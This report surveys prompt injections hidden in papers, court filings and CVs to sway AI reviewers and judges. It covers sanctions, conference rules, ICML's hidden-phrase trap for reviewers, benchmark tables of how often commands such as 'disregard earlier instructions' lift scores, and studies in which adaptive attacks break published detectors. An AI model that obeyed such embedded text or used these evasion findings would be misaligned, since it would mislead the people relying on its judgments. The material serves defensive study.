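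The instruction did not affect any ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. Spader nevertheless held that the attempt itself was wrong, as Berman (2026) explains in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*. Spader compared hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side can't see or answer. Spader also noted that the plaintiff was free to raise the court's possible use of AI in visible text, and treated the choice to hide the text as evidence of bad intent.

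Connecticut had recently adopted a court rule on AI, but its drafters were worried about unreliable output, such as invented case citations, and had not considered people who tamper with the input. Spader therefore relied on the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings. The penalty was mild. The plaintiff must now file on paper instead of electronically, but can continue the lawsuit. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

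Judge Spader used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian decision on prompt injection and another AI tool to check legal authorities, but wrote that judgment "can never be delegated to a machine in any profession".

### A retracted paper

In October 2026, a Taylor & Francis biomedical engineering journal published a paper that still contained instructions to AI reviewers. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn. *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the publisher investigated and retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies. The five authors work at Northeast Forestry University in China. Neither the university nor the lead author answered reporters' questions, but the authors confirmed to the publisher that they had added a concealed prompt to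 a revised version of the manuscript, according to a Retraction Watch report cited in *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026).

Of these incidents, this is the one where an instruction is most likely to have changed the verdict, because the journal accepted the paper. But acceptance alone doesn't show that the instruction worked, since the reviewers may not have used AI or may have approved the paper on its merits. If the authors added the text only during revision, it also could not have influenced the first round of reviews.

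The case also poses a problem for supporters of human verdicts. The journal's reviewers, editors and production staff could all have noticed the text, but an outsider caught it after publication. Arsel told Jones that reviewers don't read the papers they receive and that publishers have handed tasks such as final copyediting to machines. If that is true, a journal can formally leave every decision to people and still have nobody who reads the manuscript closely.

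### What the conferences forbid

The large machine-learning conferences have some of the most detailed rules. ICLR 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for whatever it produced. The organizers treated a hidden request for a good review as a form of collusion, because the author asks for a favorable review and the reviewer supplies one. The author broke the code of ethics even if the request failed. If it worked, the reviewer also broke the code and could not blame the model. The organizers could reject an offender's submissions without review (desk rejection).

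ICML goes further in its *Peer-review Ethics*, which forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organizers to desk-reject every submission by the same author, whether or not all the authors knew about it. ICML also keeps a list of people who have violated its standards and may share it with conferences and journals that ask. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues point out that this puts extra responsibility on the heads of research groups. If one student hides a prompt in a paper, a professor could have ten papers rejected, which would also hurt everyone who co-wrote them. The rule gives senior researchers a strong reason to check what they submit, but it also punishes people who did nothing wrong.

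For reviewers, ICML introduced two policies in 2026:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Give the paper to a language model | No | Yes, if the service protects privacy |
| Ask about background or related work | No | Yes |
| Polish the finished review | No | Yes |
| Ask for a summary of the paper | No | No |
| Ask for strengths, weaknesses or a draft review | No | No |

Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers. In return, any author of such a paper who also reviewed for the conference had to be willing to follow Policy A.

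The ICML 2026 organizers chose two policies on LLM use in reviews because researchers disagreed. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 500 past reviewers, 74 of whom replied. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. When considering the question as authors, about half would have required the ban. These figures are rough because so few people replied, but a single rule would have upset many people.

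Policy B is stricter than letting AI advise and people decide, because it bars reviewers from asking AI for advice on a paper's quality. Under AAAI-26's looser arrangement, AI reviews criticized each paper but gave no score, and people made the final decisions.

Neither arrangement fully protects the human reader from embedded instructions. Masnick and Moody recount a 2025 warning from the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel that hidden text in a legal brief could bias an AI summary. A judge who relied on such a summary could be misled without asking the tool for a verdict. ICML's ban on summaries reduces this risk, but under Policy B reviewers may still ask the model to explain a difficult passage, and a slanted explanation could raise their opinion of the paper.

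### How ICML caught its own reviewers

ICML enforced Policy A by hiding its own instructions in each PDF for any language model to include two particular phrases in the review. The organizers picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A review that contained both phrases was therefore strong evidence that the reviewer had given the paper to a model and used its output. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

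*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that the method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. The organizers checked each case by hand and deleted the reviews. They calculated a 0.0001 chance that the method would wrongly flag even one review. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting a paper, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions.

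These 795 reviews were only about 1% of the total, but the method catches only careless reviewers. It would have missed anyone who noticed the instruction or rewrote the model's text, and news of the method spread early in the review period. The result still matters for the argument about human verdicts, because several hundred reviewers gave papers to a language model after promising not to. An author's hidden instruction could therefore have reached the model even in a process that banned AI.

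NeurIPS adopted the method in 2026 and met more resistance. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Auer had rejected a paper after finding hidden text in it, thinking its authors were responsible, but changed his mind when he found similar text in a second paper. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews copied from AI.

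Auer's mistake shows a practical problem with punishing hidden instructions. When organizers and authors both hide text in papers, finding it no longer proves misconduct. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalize the paper, but this helps only if reviewers ask first. It would be safer to compare the reviewer's copy with the submitted file before accusing anyone.

Lin describes teachers who set similar traps by hiding instructions in assignments so that an essay written by a chatbot will contain odd words. These traps pass Lin's test because they reveal the use of AI without improving anyone's grade.

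### Publishers and courts

Journals have less consistent rules than conferences. Lin cites a study of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% banned AI from peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. In July 2025, Elsevier prohibited reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed some use if reviewers disclosed it. Someone who reviews for several journals may therefore break one journal's rules by doing what another allows.

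Taylor & Francis acted under its existing editorial policies, and Spader under a court's general powers, so institutions don't always need a new rule to punish an attempt. But a specific rule gives fair warning and makes it harder to plead ignorance. New guidelines in South Korea ban hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). In Brazil, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, treats hidden prompts as a new form of bad-faith litigation.

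### Too few people

The main practical objection is that there are not enough qualified people, and requiring a careful human verdict on every paper would not create more of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, report that the Web of Science, an index of research papers, added about 2.53 million studies in 2024, 48% more than in 2015. Researchers spent an estimated 100 million unpaid hours on peer review in 2020.

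Tired reviewers also turn to AI in private. Lin cites an estimate that language models substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in AI conference reviews written after ChatGPT appeared. Such reviews tended to arrive close to the deadline, and their writers engaged less with authors' replies. Lin concludes that a complete ban is unlikely to work and prefers an official AI review that everyone knows about, as at AAAI-26. The organizers can then test the system for weaknesses, which they can't do with a chatbot that a reviewer uses privately.

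Jones's earlier article, *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* (2026), reports that two Harvard professors now consider AI reviews better than the best human ones by every measure. One of them had set out to prove the value of human reviews. Their conclusion deserves attention because it casts doubt on the future of a peer-review service they run. But a system can write excellent reviews of honest papers and still fail on one that contains a hidden instruction. And if AI reviews are better, the person who decides should see them, but their quality doesn't by itself justify removing that person.

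A less labor-intensive compromise is to have people decide only the cases that matter most or that someone disputes, which Wang, Liu and colleagues see as a feature of trustworthy systems. This protects people who are scored too low, because they can appeal. It is less effective against undeserved high scores, because an applicant who got one through a hidden instruction has no reason to complain.

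Random checks find few attacks when attacks are rare. In the university example, 50 of 10,000 submissions contained injections. If staff read a random 500, they would find two or three of the 50 on average. The detector found 45 with about the same amount of reading. Random checks are still useful for estimating how many attacks the detector misses.

In hiring, a human decision at the end of the process protects the employer better than it protects the other applicants. Suppose a program ranks 300 CVs and a recruiter reads the top ten. If a hidden instruction lifts a weak CV into the top ten, the recruiter may well spot its weakness and reject it, but will never read the CV of the honest applicant it pushed into eleventh place.

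### Deferring to the machine

Even a person who sees every case may simply agree with the machine. Let d be the share of cases in which the person accepts the machine's verdict without checking, m the share of attacks that mislead the machine, and h the share of attacked cases that the person would get wrong after an independent check. Then

share of attacked cases with a wrong verdict = d × m + (1 − d) × h

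Suppose the 50 injections would mislead the university's grading model 60% of the time, and teachers who read the essays independently would misjudge 10% of them. The model alone would get 30 of the 50 marks wrong, while teachers who always read independently would get 5 wrong. But if teachers accepted the model's mark in four cases out of five, 25 would be wrong, so they would prevent only 5 of the 30 errors.

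These percentages are invented, and the real d probably varies widely between a judge with one case and a teacher with 200 essays. The over-reliance on AI that Schlichtkrull warns of would make d high, but most AAAI-26 reviewers reported that the AI reviews had not swayed them. Such self-reports are weak evidence of independence, because people don't always know what influenced them. The AI reviews also had no scores, which makes them harder to accept blindly than a suggested mark.

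ICML may provide better evidence. Its organizers reserved the right to assign some reviewers to Policy A or Policy B at random, within the limits reviewers and authors had agreed to, and to compare the scores. A difference would show that access to a language model affects reviewers' judgments even when they aren't allowed to ask it for an opinion. To measure deference directly, researchers could give reviewers the same paper with either an honest AI verdict or a manipulated one, and measure how much the reviewers' scores differed.

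One way to reduce deference is to have the person decide first. In ICML's example of good practice under Policy B, reviewers write down the paper's strengths and weaknesses and their overall judgment without the model, then use it only to polish the text. A teacher could likewise choose a mark before seeing the machine's. But the teacher would then have to read every essay, so the machine would serve as a check on the teacher and save little work.

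### Whether penalties deter

A penalty discourages an attack only if the attacker has a reasonable fear of getting caught. In a court case, cheating is a bad bet financially if

p × F > (1 − p) × q × G

where p is the chance that the court finds the hidden text, F is the fine, G is the value of the claim and q is the amount by which an undetected instruction raises the chance of winning. The formula assumes that a party who gets caught gains nothing from the instruction. In Pará, F was 10% of G. If an undetected instruction raised the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the fine would outweigh the expected gain only when p was above one third. If it raised the chance by 20 points, p would have to exceed two thirds. For a lawyer, a referral to the bar association may be a greater deterrent than the fine, because it can threaten a whole career.

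Nobody knows p. People discovered the preprints, the Connecticut filing and the retracted paper, while Galileu reportedly caught the Brazilian cases. These detections are little help in estimating the share of attacks that go unnoticed, because there is no count of the undetected ones. The known cases may also be unusually clumsy. Some authors left their instructions in public preprints, and the Connecticut plaintiff left suspicious white space and then hid more text after a warning. An institution could estimate its own detection rate by adding test documents with hidden instructions to its normal workload and counting how many its staff and software find.

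There is equally little evidence on how people respond to the new rules. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records. It found good evidence that manipulation occurs and that conferences have responded, but much less on how authors and reviewers adapt afterward. It also cautions that adopting a safeguard does not show that it deters anyone. Authors who fear a penalty might stop trying to influence AI reviewers, or they might switch to persuasive wording, which contains no hidden text to find and would be hard to ban.

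## Do embedded instructions still sway current models?

Hidden instructions still sway some language models, which is the main reason conferences search papers for them and punish authors who include them. Some recent models ignore the simplest instructions most of the time, and developers report that resistance is still improving, but a single sentence is enough to sway other models from the same period.

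### 898 papers with and without an instruction

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind RobustJudge, tested 12 models as paper reviewers in May 2026. Each model reviewed 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, then reviewed them again with a hidden sentence with instructions to disregard its earlier instructions and write only a positive review. Nothing else changed, so a large difference between the two sets of reviews must come from the hidden sentence.

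The researchers looked only at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the sentence, because these had the most room to rise. For this group, they measured how often the score rose at all, how often it reached 8 or more, and how often the review listed fewer weaknesses. The second measure is

share lifted = (papers below 8 before and at 8 or more after) ÷ (papers below 8 before)

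An 8 means "accept" on ICLR's scale. The group also includes papers with a 6, or "borderline accept", so not all were weak. The table shows the share of papers lifted for 11 of the models.

| Model | Version from | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 52.8% | 57.7% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
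| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 44.1% | 46.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |

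OpenAI's models became much more resistant between 2024 and 2026, while Google's Flash models hardly changed in a year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model tested, was among the easiest to mislead. A model's release date therefore predicts its resistance poorly, and its developer matters more.

The twelfth model, Meta's Llama 3.3, gave almost every paper an 8 or more even without embedded instructions. Only about eight of the ICLR 2025 papers scored lower without them, and three of those rose to 8 or more with them, so the model's percentages mean little.

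Harsh grading could explain some of the low figures. GPT-5.4-mini gave at least 99% of the papers at each conference a score below 8, so the hidden instruction might have raised scores without bringing them up to the threshold. But the first measure, which counts any rise, shows a similar pattern. The hidden sentence raised 7% to 13% of GPT-5.4's scores and 8% to 22% of GPT-5.4-mini's, compared with 73% to 79% for the three Gemini models. The newer OpenAI models' resistance is therefore mostly real.

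With the hidden sentence in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely raised a paper's score, but it listed fewer weaknesses for 38% to 41% of the papers. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can give the same score and still write a gentler review. This would matter where people read AI reviews without scores, as at AAAI-26. But the number of weaknesses might also vary between two reviews of the same clean paper, even at the most predictable setting, which the researchers used. A second review of each clean paper would show how much of the drop is ordinary variation.

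The main test used one sentence in one position. In a smaller test on Gemini 3 Flash, the share lifted ranged from 32% to 100% across five wordings. Changing only the position moved it between 48% and 87%. GPT-5.4's low rates therefore show that it resists one familiar instruction, but a different wording might sway it more often. The Google and Anthropic models tested were all smaller, cheaper ones, so the results provide little evidence about those companies' best models.

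### Why researchers need a clean score

A paper can score highly after an attack because the model already scored it highly without one. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Publish to Perish* with one of the hidden instructions from the real preprints. They had GPT-4o review two papers that ICLR had rejected, five times each in their original form, and the average scores were 8.3 and 8 out of 10. After they added the instruction, the averages were 8.7 and 8. GPT-4o also continued to list weaknesses, although the instruction told it not to.

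Someone who tested only the altered version would have seen a rejected paper score 8.7 and might have concluded that the attack worked. The effect is the difference between the scores with and without the inserted text t:

effect = R(p + t) − R(p)

For these papers, the effect was 0.4 and 0 points. With five reviews per version, even the 0.4 could be chance.

This result suggests that some of the researchers who hid instructions in preprints took a serious risk for almost no benefit. It does not show that GPT-4o was safe, because in wider tests Collu and colleagues' own instructions generally succeeded against it on 26 rejected papers. Instructions from earlier papers either had no effect or worked less well than theirs.

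How much damage a high success rate represents also depends on the clean scores. In the 898-paper test, GPT-4o-mini gave at least an 8 to 30% of the ICLR 2023 papers before the attack and to about 94% with the hidden sentence added. Gemini 3 Flash went from 87% to about 95% on the ICLR 2025 papers. (Both post-attack figures assume that papers already scoring at least 8 stayed there.) The attack did far more damage in the first case because GPT-4o-mini had at least been separating some papers from others. A conference that relied on Gemini 3 Flash would have had a problem even without the attack.

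### Asking for low scores as a test

An instruction to praise a paper can barely raise the acceptance rate of a model that already accepts nearly everything. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, therefore also tested the opposite instruction. Ten models reviewed 1,000 ICLR 2024 submissions in three versions: without an instruction, with one asking for high scores, and with one asking for low scores. The next table shows the share of papers each model rated 6 or higher, which is at least a borderline acceptance. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

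| Model | Asked for low scores | No instruction | Asked for high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 94% | 99% |
| Ministral 8B | 42% | 89% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 17% | 12% | 14% |
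| DeepSeek R1 70B | 5% | 6% | 5% |

An instruction asking for high scores raised Mistral Medium's acceptance rate by only one point, because the model already accepted 99% of papers. An instruction asking for low scores cut the rate to 0%, which shows that the inserted text completely controlled the verdict. Authors would never ask for low scores, and rivals usually can't edit each other's papers, but developers can use such an instruction to find a weakness that generous scores would hide.

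The last three models seemed unaffected because between 56% and 70% of their ratings were invalid, usually a 4, which is not on ICLR's scale. They ignored the attacker's instructions but also failed to follow the reviewer's. Keuper speculated that models become easier to manipulate as they get better at following instructions. GPT-5.4's later results suggest that training can improve instruction-following without making a model easier to manipulate.

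Keuper inserted the instruction directly into the text that the models received, so these figures apply only when hidden text survives the conversion from PDF. In a separate check of five ways to read a PDF, three passed the hidden text to the model. The other two did not, because they worked from an image of the page, where the hidden words were invisible. A conference could therefore block many hidden instructions by changing how it reads files, without changing the model.

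GPT-5-mini's results differed greatly between the two studies. Keuper's instruction raised its acceptance rate from 54% to 100%, so every paper it had rated below 6 must have received a higher score. In the 898-paper test, the model raised its scores for only 10% to 20% of the papers rated below 8. The higher threshold can't explain the difference, because the 898-paper test counted any rise in score.

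The wording of the instructions is one possible explanation. Li and colleagues used the well-known command to disregard earlier instructions, which a developer would probably include in training. Keuper's text instead described the paper as very good and asked for high scores. It also came at the start of the user's message, just before the paper. A model that follows OpenAI's instruction hierarchy gives the user's message more authority than material from a tool, so it would have some reason to treat the text as a real request. The same can happen when a hurried reviewer pastes a paper into a chat window. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the studies. Testing both instructions on the same papers with the same software would show which explanation is right.

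### Commands and misleading content

The papers in these tests contained plain requests. In October 2026, Maloyan compared a direct command with two more elaborate attacks on five judge models. One attack put a run of rare words before the command, and the other surrounded the command with misleading context. Success was defined as in Maloyan's committee tests. Each figure comes from 200 attempts across four tasks, with a margin of error of six to seven points.

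| Judge | Direct command | Rare words | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% |

The two commercial models resisted every attack better than the three open ones. Size made less difference within the Gemma family, where the larger model did somewhat better against the direct command but no better against misleading context. The rare words lowered the attack's success rate against all five judges, so a more complicated attack is not always stronger.

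Maloyan calls the direct command an instruction attack and the other two content attacks. The distinction matters for defense because a filter can look for the wording of a command, while Maloyan recommends using a committee of models against manipulated content. Both content attacks still include a command, so the experiment shows how the surrounding text changes a command's effect but can't show whether content alone would shift the verdict.

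Misleading context succeeded about nine points more often than the direct command against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. That is suggestive, but Maloyan calculates that 200 attempts per model are enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 14 points. Although the thesis is recent, GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, so these rates are a poor estimate for a judge chosen today.

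### What developers report

The newest results come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which an automated attacker wrote the injections. OpenAI also trains its models against this kind of attacker. The model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules.

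OpenAI's other models also do worse when the attack comes from outside content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for the previous generation. The indirect figure is more relevant to assessors because their main exposure is to outside content.

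An outside test gave a less flattering result. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that had been selected from its public competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success in 15 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

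A value of 8.5% would make p about 0.6%. The true average for a single attempt is probably higher, because some scenarios are easier than others. That average matters more than the 8.5% for an author with only one attempt.

Anthropic also reports progress. In June 2026, it announced that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and its system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection. The news site SecurityWeek reports that one automated attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, but those tests date from 2025 and concern older models.

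These tests mostly measure whether an AI agent takes a forbidden action. Gray Swan's scenarios involve stealing or destroying data, compromising a system, or making unauthorized payments. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which an injection has to extract sensitive information from a user's conversation. A grader without tools can't do most of these things, but it can still give an essay an undeserved 10.

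Models that resist injected instructions to take forbidden actions may still be swayed by requests for a high score, because such requests are so close to a reviewer's task. Partial success also matters more for scores. An injection can move a reviewer's score from a 5 to a 6 without any sign that something has gone wrong, whereas an agent told to make a payment either makes it or doesn't.

Some evidence suggests that models that resist injections in agent tasks also resist them when assessing papers. OpenAI trains its models to resist injections in agent tasks, and its newer models also did well in the 898-paper test. But GPT-5-mini's results in Keuper's study show that such a model can still follow a request for a high score. A developer could test this directly by having its models score papers or essays with and without an embedded instruction, then reporting the share of changed scores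 in its system cards.

### When the task or verdict changes

A judge can be swayed even when a question has a clear right answer. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave six models PDFs with simple arithmetic questions and added an instruction to choose a particular answer. GPT-4o correctly marked "1+2=3" as true in the clean file but marked it false when instructed to, whether or not a human reader could see the instruction. The researchers used only four short question sheets, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does. RobustJudge found that judgments of mathematics were harder to manipulate than judgments of summaries, though it mostly used different attacks.

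Results can also differ between similar sets of papers. In the 898-paper test, the hidden sentence raised the scores of 92% of the ICLR 2023 papers that GPT-4o-mini had scored lower, but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. The instruction and rating scale were the same for both years, and the cause of the difference is unclear. A conference that tested a model on last year's submissions could therefore get a misleading estimate of the effect on this year's.

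Switching a model from reviewing to fact-checking can make an even larger difference. As a reviewer, GPT-5.4 almost never raised a paper's score to 8. But in the test of planted evidence by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, it lost most of its accuracy when two of three documents contained instructions and it made a single judgment. Altered facts in two documents reduced accuracy much less, so the loss of useful evidence probably does not explain the whole drop. An attacker can put instructions in several of the pages a fact-checker reads, while an author usually controls only one paper.

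The effect of a small shift in score depends on how the score is used. The attacks in RobustJudge often raised GPT-5's scores, but usually only slightly. If a university passes every essay that scores 5 or more, a rise from 7 to 7.5 doesn't change the result. If an employer ranks 300 CVs and reads the top ten, the same rise could move an applicant past dozens of others with nearly equal scores. The employer would learn more from a test that counts how many places a CV gains than from one that measures the average rise in score.

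## Do defences hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Most of the figures so far come from static tests, in which researchers run a defense against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real author can change the attack. If the university's detector catches 45 of 50 injections this year and students find out which wordings it flags, they will use other wordings next year, and 90% will no longer be a good estimate of the catch rate. Researchers call someone who knows about a defense and works around it an adaptive attacker. Security engineers have long assumed that they face such attackers. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

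### The precedent of image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers had already faced this problem with image classifiers. In the early 2010s, they found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier choose the wrong label. Many groups published defenses, and other groups regularly broke them with small variations on known attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered images. Training a classifier on a fixed collection of altered images helped only briefly. The training that worked searched for new attacks on the current version of the model at every step, but it protected only against the kinds of change it had included. SafeReview applies the same principle to hidden prompts in papers.

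*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that language-model researchers have neglected this history. Most of them test a new defence on published collections of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program not adapted to it. A low attack success rate in such a test may only mean that nobody tried hard to break the defence.

### Twelve defenses under pressure

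In that paper, a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve published defenses. Ten address prompt injection, and the other two are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content. The researchers distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with the most access can inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations, one with less sees the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, and one with the least sees only the outputs. The researchers allowed plenty of computing power at every level because they were more interested in whether anyone could break a defense than in how much computation that took.

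Researchers tested twelve defenses with attacks from four sources: calculations on a model's internals, an attacking model that learns by trial and error, a search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and people. In the original evaluations of most of these defenses, attacks had success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

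The next table shows how the search performed on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with two of the models tested. Each pair of numbers gives the success rate of a fixed attack, then that of the search. The last column shows how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks Gemini completed with the defense in place.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → search | Tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
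| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Marking (Spotlighting) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues summarize the results for marking and sandwiching as a rise in attack success rates from as little as 1% to over 95% when attackers adapted. The 1% comes from combining marking with Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack worked 28% of the time despite the marking, so this weakness was already visible in the static test. GPT-5 Mini is more worrying because it blocked every fixed attack even without a defense, so it would have seemed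 safe to anyone who stopped testing there. The adaptive search then succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios, and marking reduced that to 47%.

Models trained to ignore instructions in data did no better. The attacking model got StruQ to output the target phrase in every case tested. Meta-SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo, but it failed in 96% of the scenarios here.

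Two other defences depend on keeping something secret from the attacker. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless substitute task, and raises an alarm if the same actions appear both times. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with a full description. Most of the attack's success therefore came from repeated searching, and keeping the method secret would have prevented little of it. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the submission, and treats a missing word as a sign of injection. It was tested on a model that sorted short texts, which makes this the closest of the twelve tests to an automated assessor. The attack made the model do a different sorting task from the one it had been given, with over 80% accuracy, and Data Sentinel did not detect it.

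The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as they refined their attacks. Together, the participants beat every challenge, including 29 scenarios that the search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios, and the best individual participant managed 75%. The individual's figure is the fairer comparison with the search, because hundreds of people have far more chances than one program run once.

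Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which an agent plans all its actions before reading any outside text, because an injection would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such designs suit only some tasks. Like privilege separation, these designs protect actions better than judgments.

### Why detectors can't simply be stricter

Many of the injections that got past the detectors read like ordinary office messages. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a detector could not flag them without also flagging far more harmless text. PIGuard was the hardest detector to evade, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. A high rate of false alarms doesn't guarantee safety, since the Protect AI detector was just as disruptive as PIGuard but offered much less protection.

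The search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage few authors would have. A job applicant who gets a standard rejection letter can't tell whether a detector flagged the CV, let alone how confident it was.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to trick a simulated email assistant into sending a message its user had not asked for. Participants knew in general terms which defenses they faced. After each attempt, they learned whether a detector had caught the email and whether the assistant had acted on it, but they could not read the assistant's reply. To limit false positives, the organizers set each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails in their calibration data, and later checked the rate on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

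| Defense | Teams that beat it | Average failed attempts before first success | Harmless Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 0.0% |
| Probe on a model's activations | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0% |
| Second language model | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| Marking | 52.9% | – | – |
| All combined | 16.6% | – | 10.0% |

The first column covers GPT-4o-mini in a scenario where the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email. The second covers all first-phase scenarios and counts only teams that eventually succeeded.

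In that phase, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. This figure isn't directly comparable with the rates above 90% in the later study. Nasr and colleagues count a scenario as lost if any one of up to 800 attempts succeeds, while the 1% is a share of individual attempts, including those by beginners and people who were only probing the system. Abdelnabi and colleagues also count by team, and one in six teams beat even the combined defenses.

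The organizers then strengthened several defences and ran a second phase. Nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini this time, although the leaderboard shows three successes against the same combination on Phi-3, a weaker model. The second phase drew about a quarter as many attempts as the first, and the organizers made so many changes at once that they can't tell which ones helped.

The combination flagged 10% of the Enron emails, which the organizers consider too high for real use without further adjustment. In the university example, flagging at that rate would put about 995 honest submissions under suspicion.

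### Tests by outsiders in 2025 and 2026

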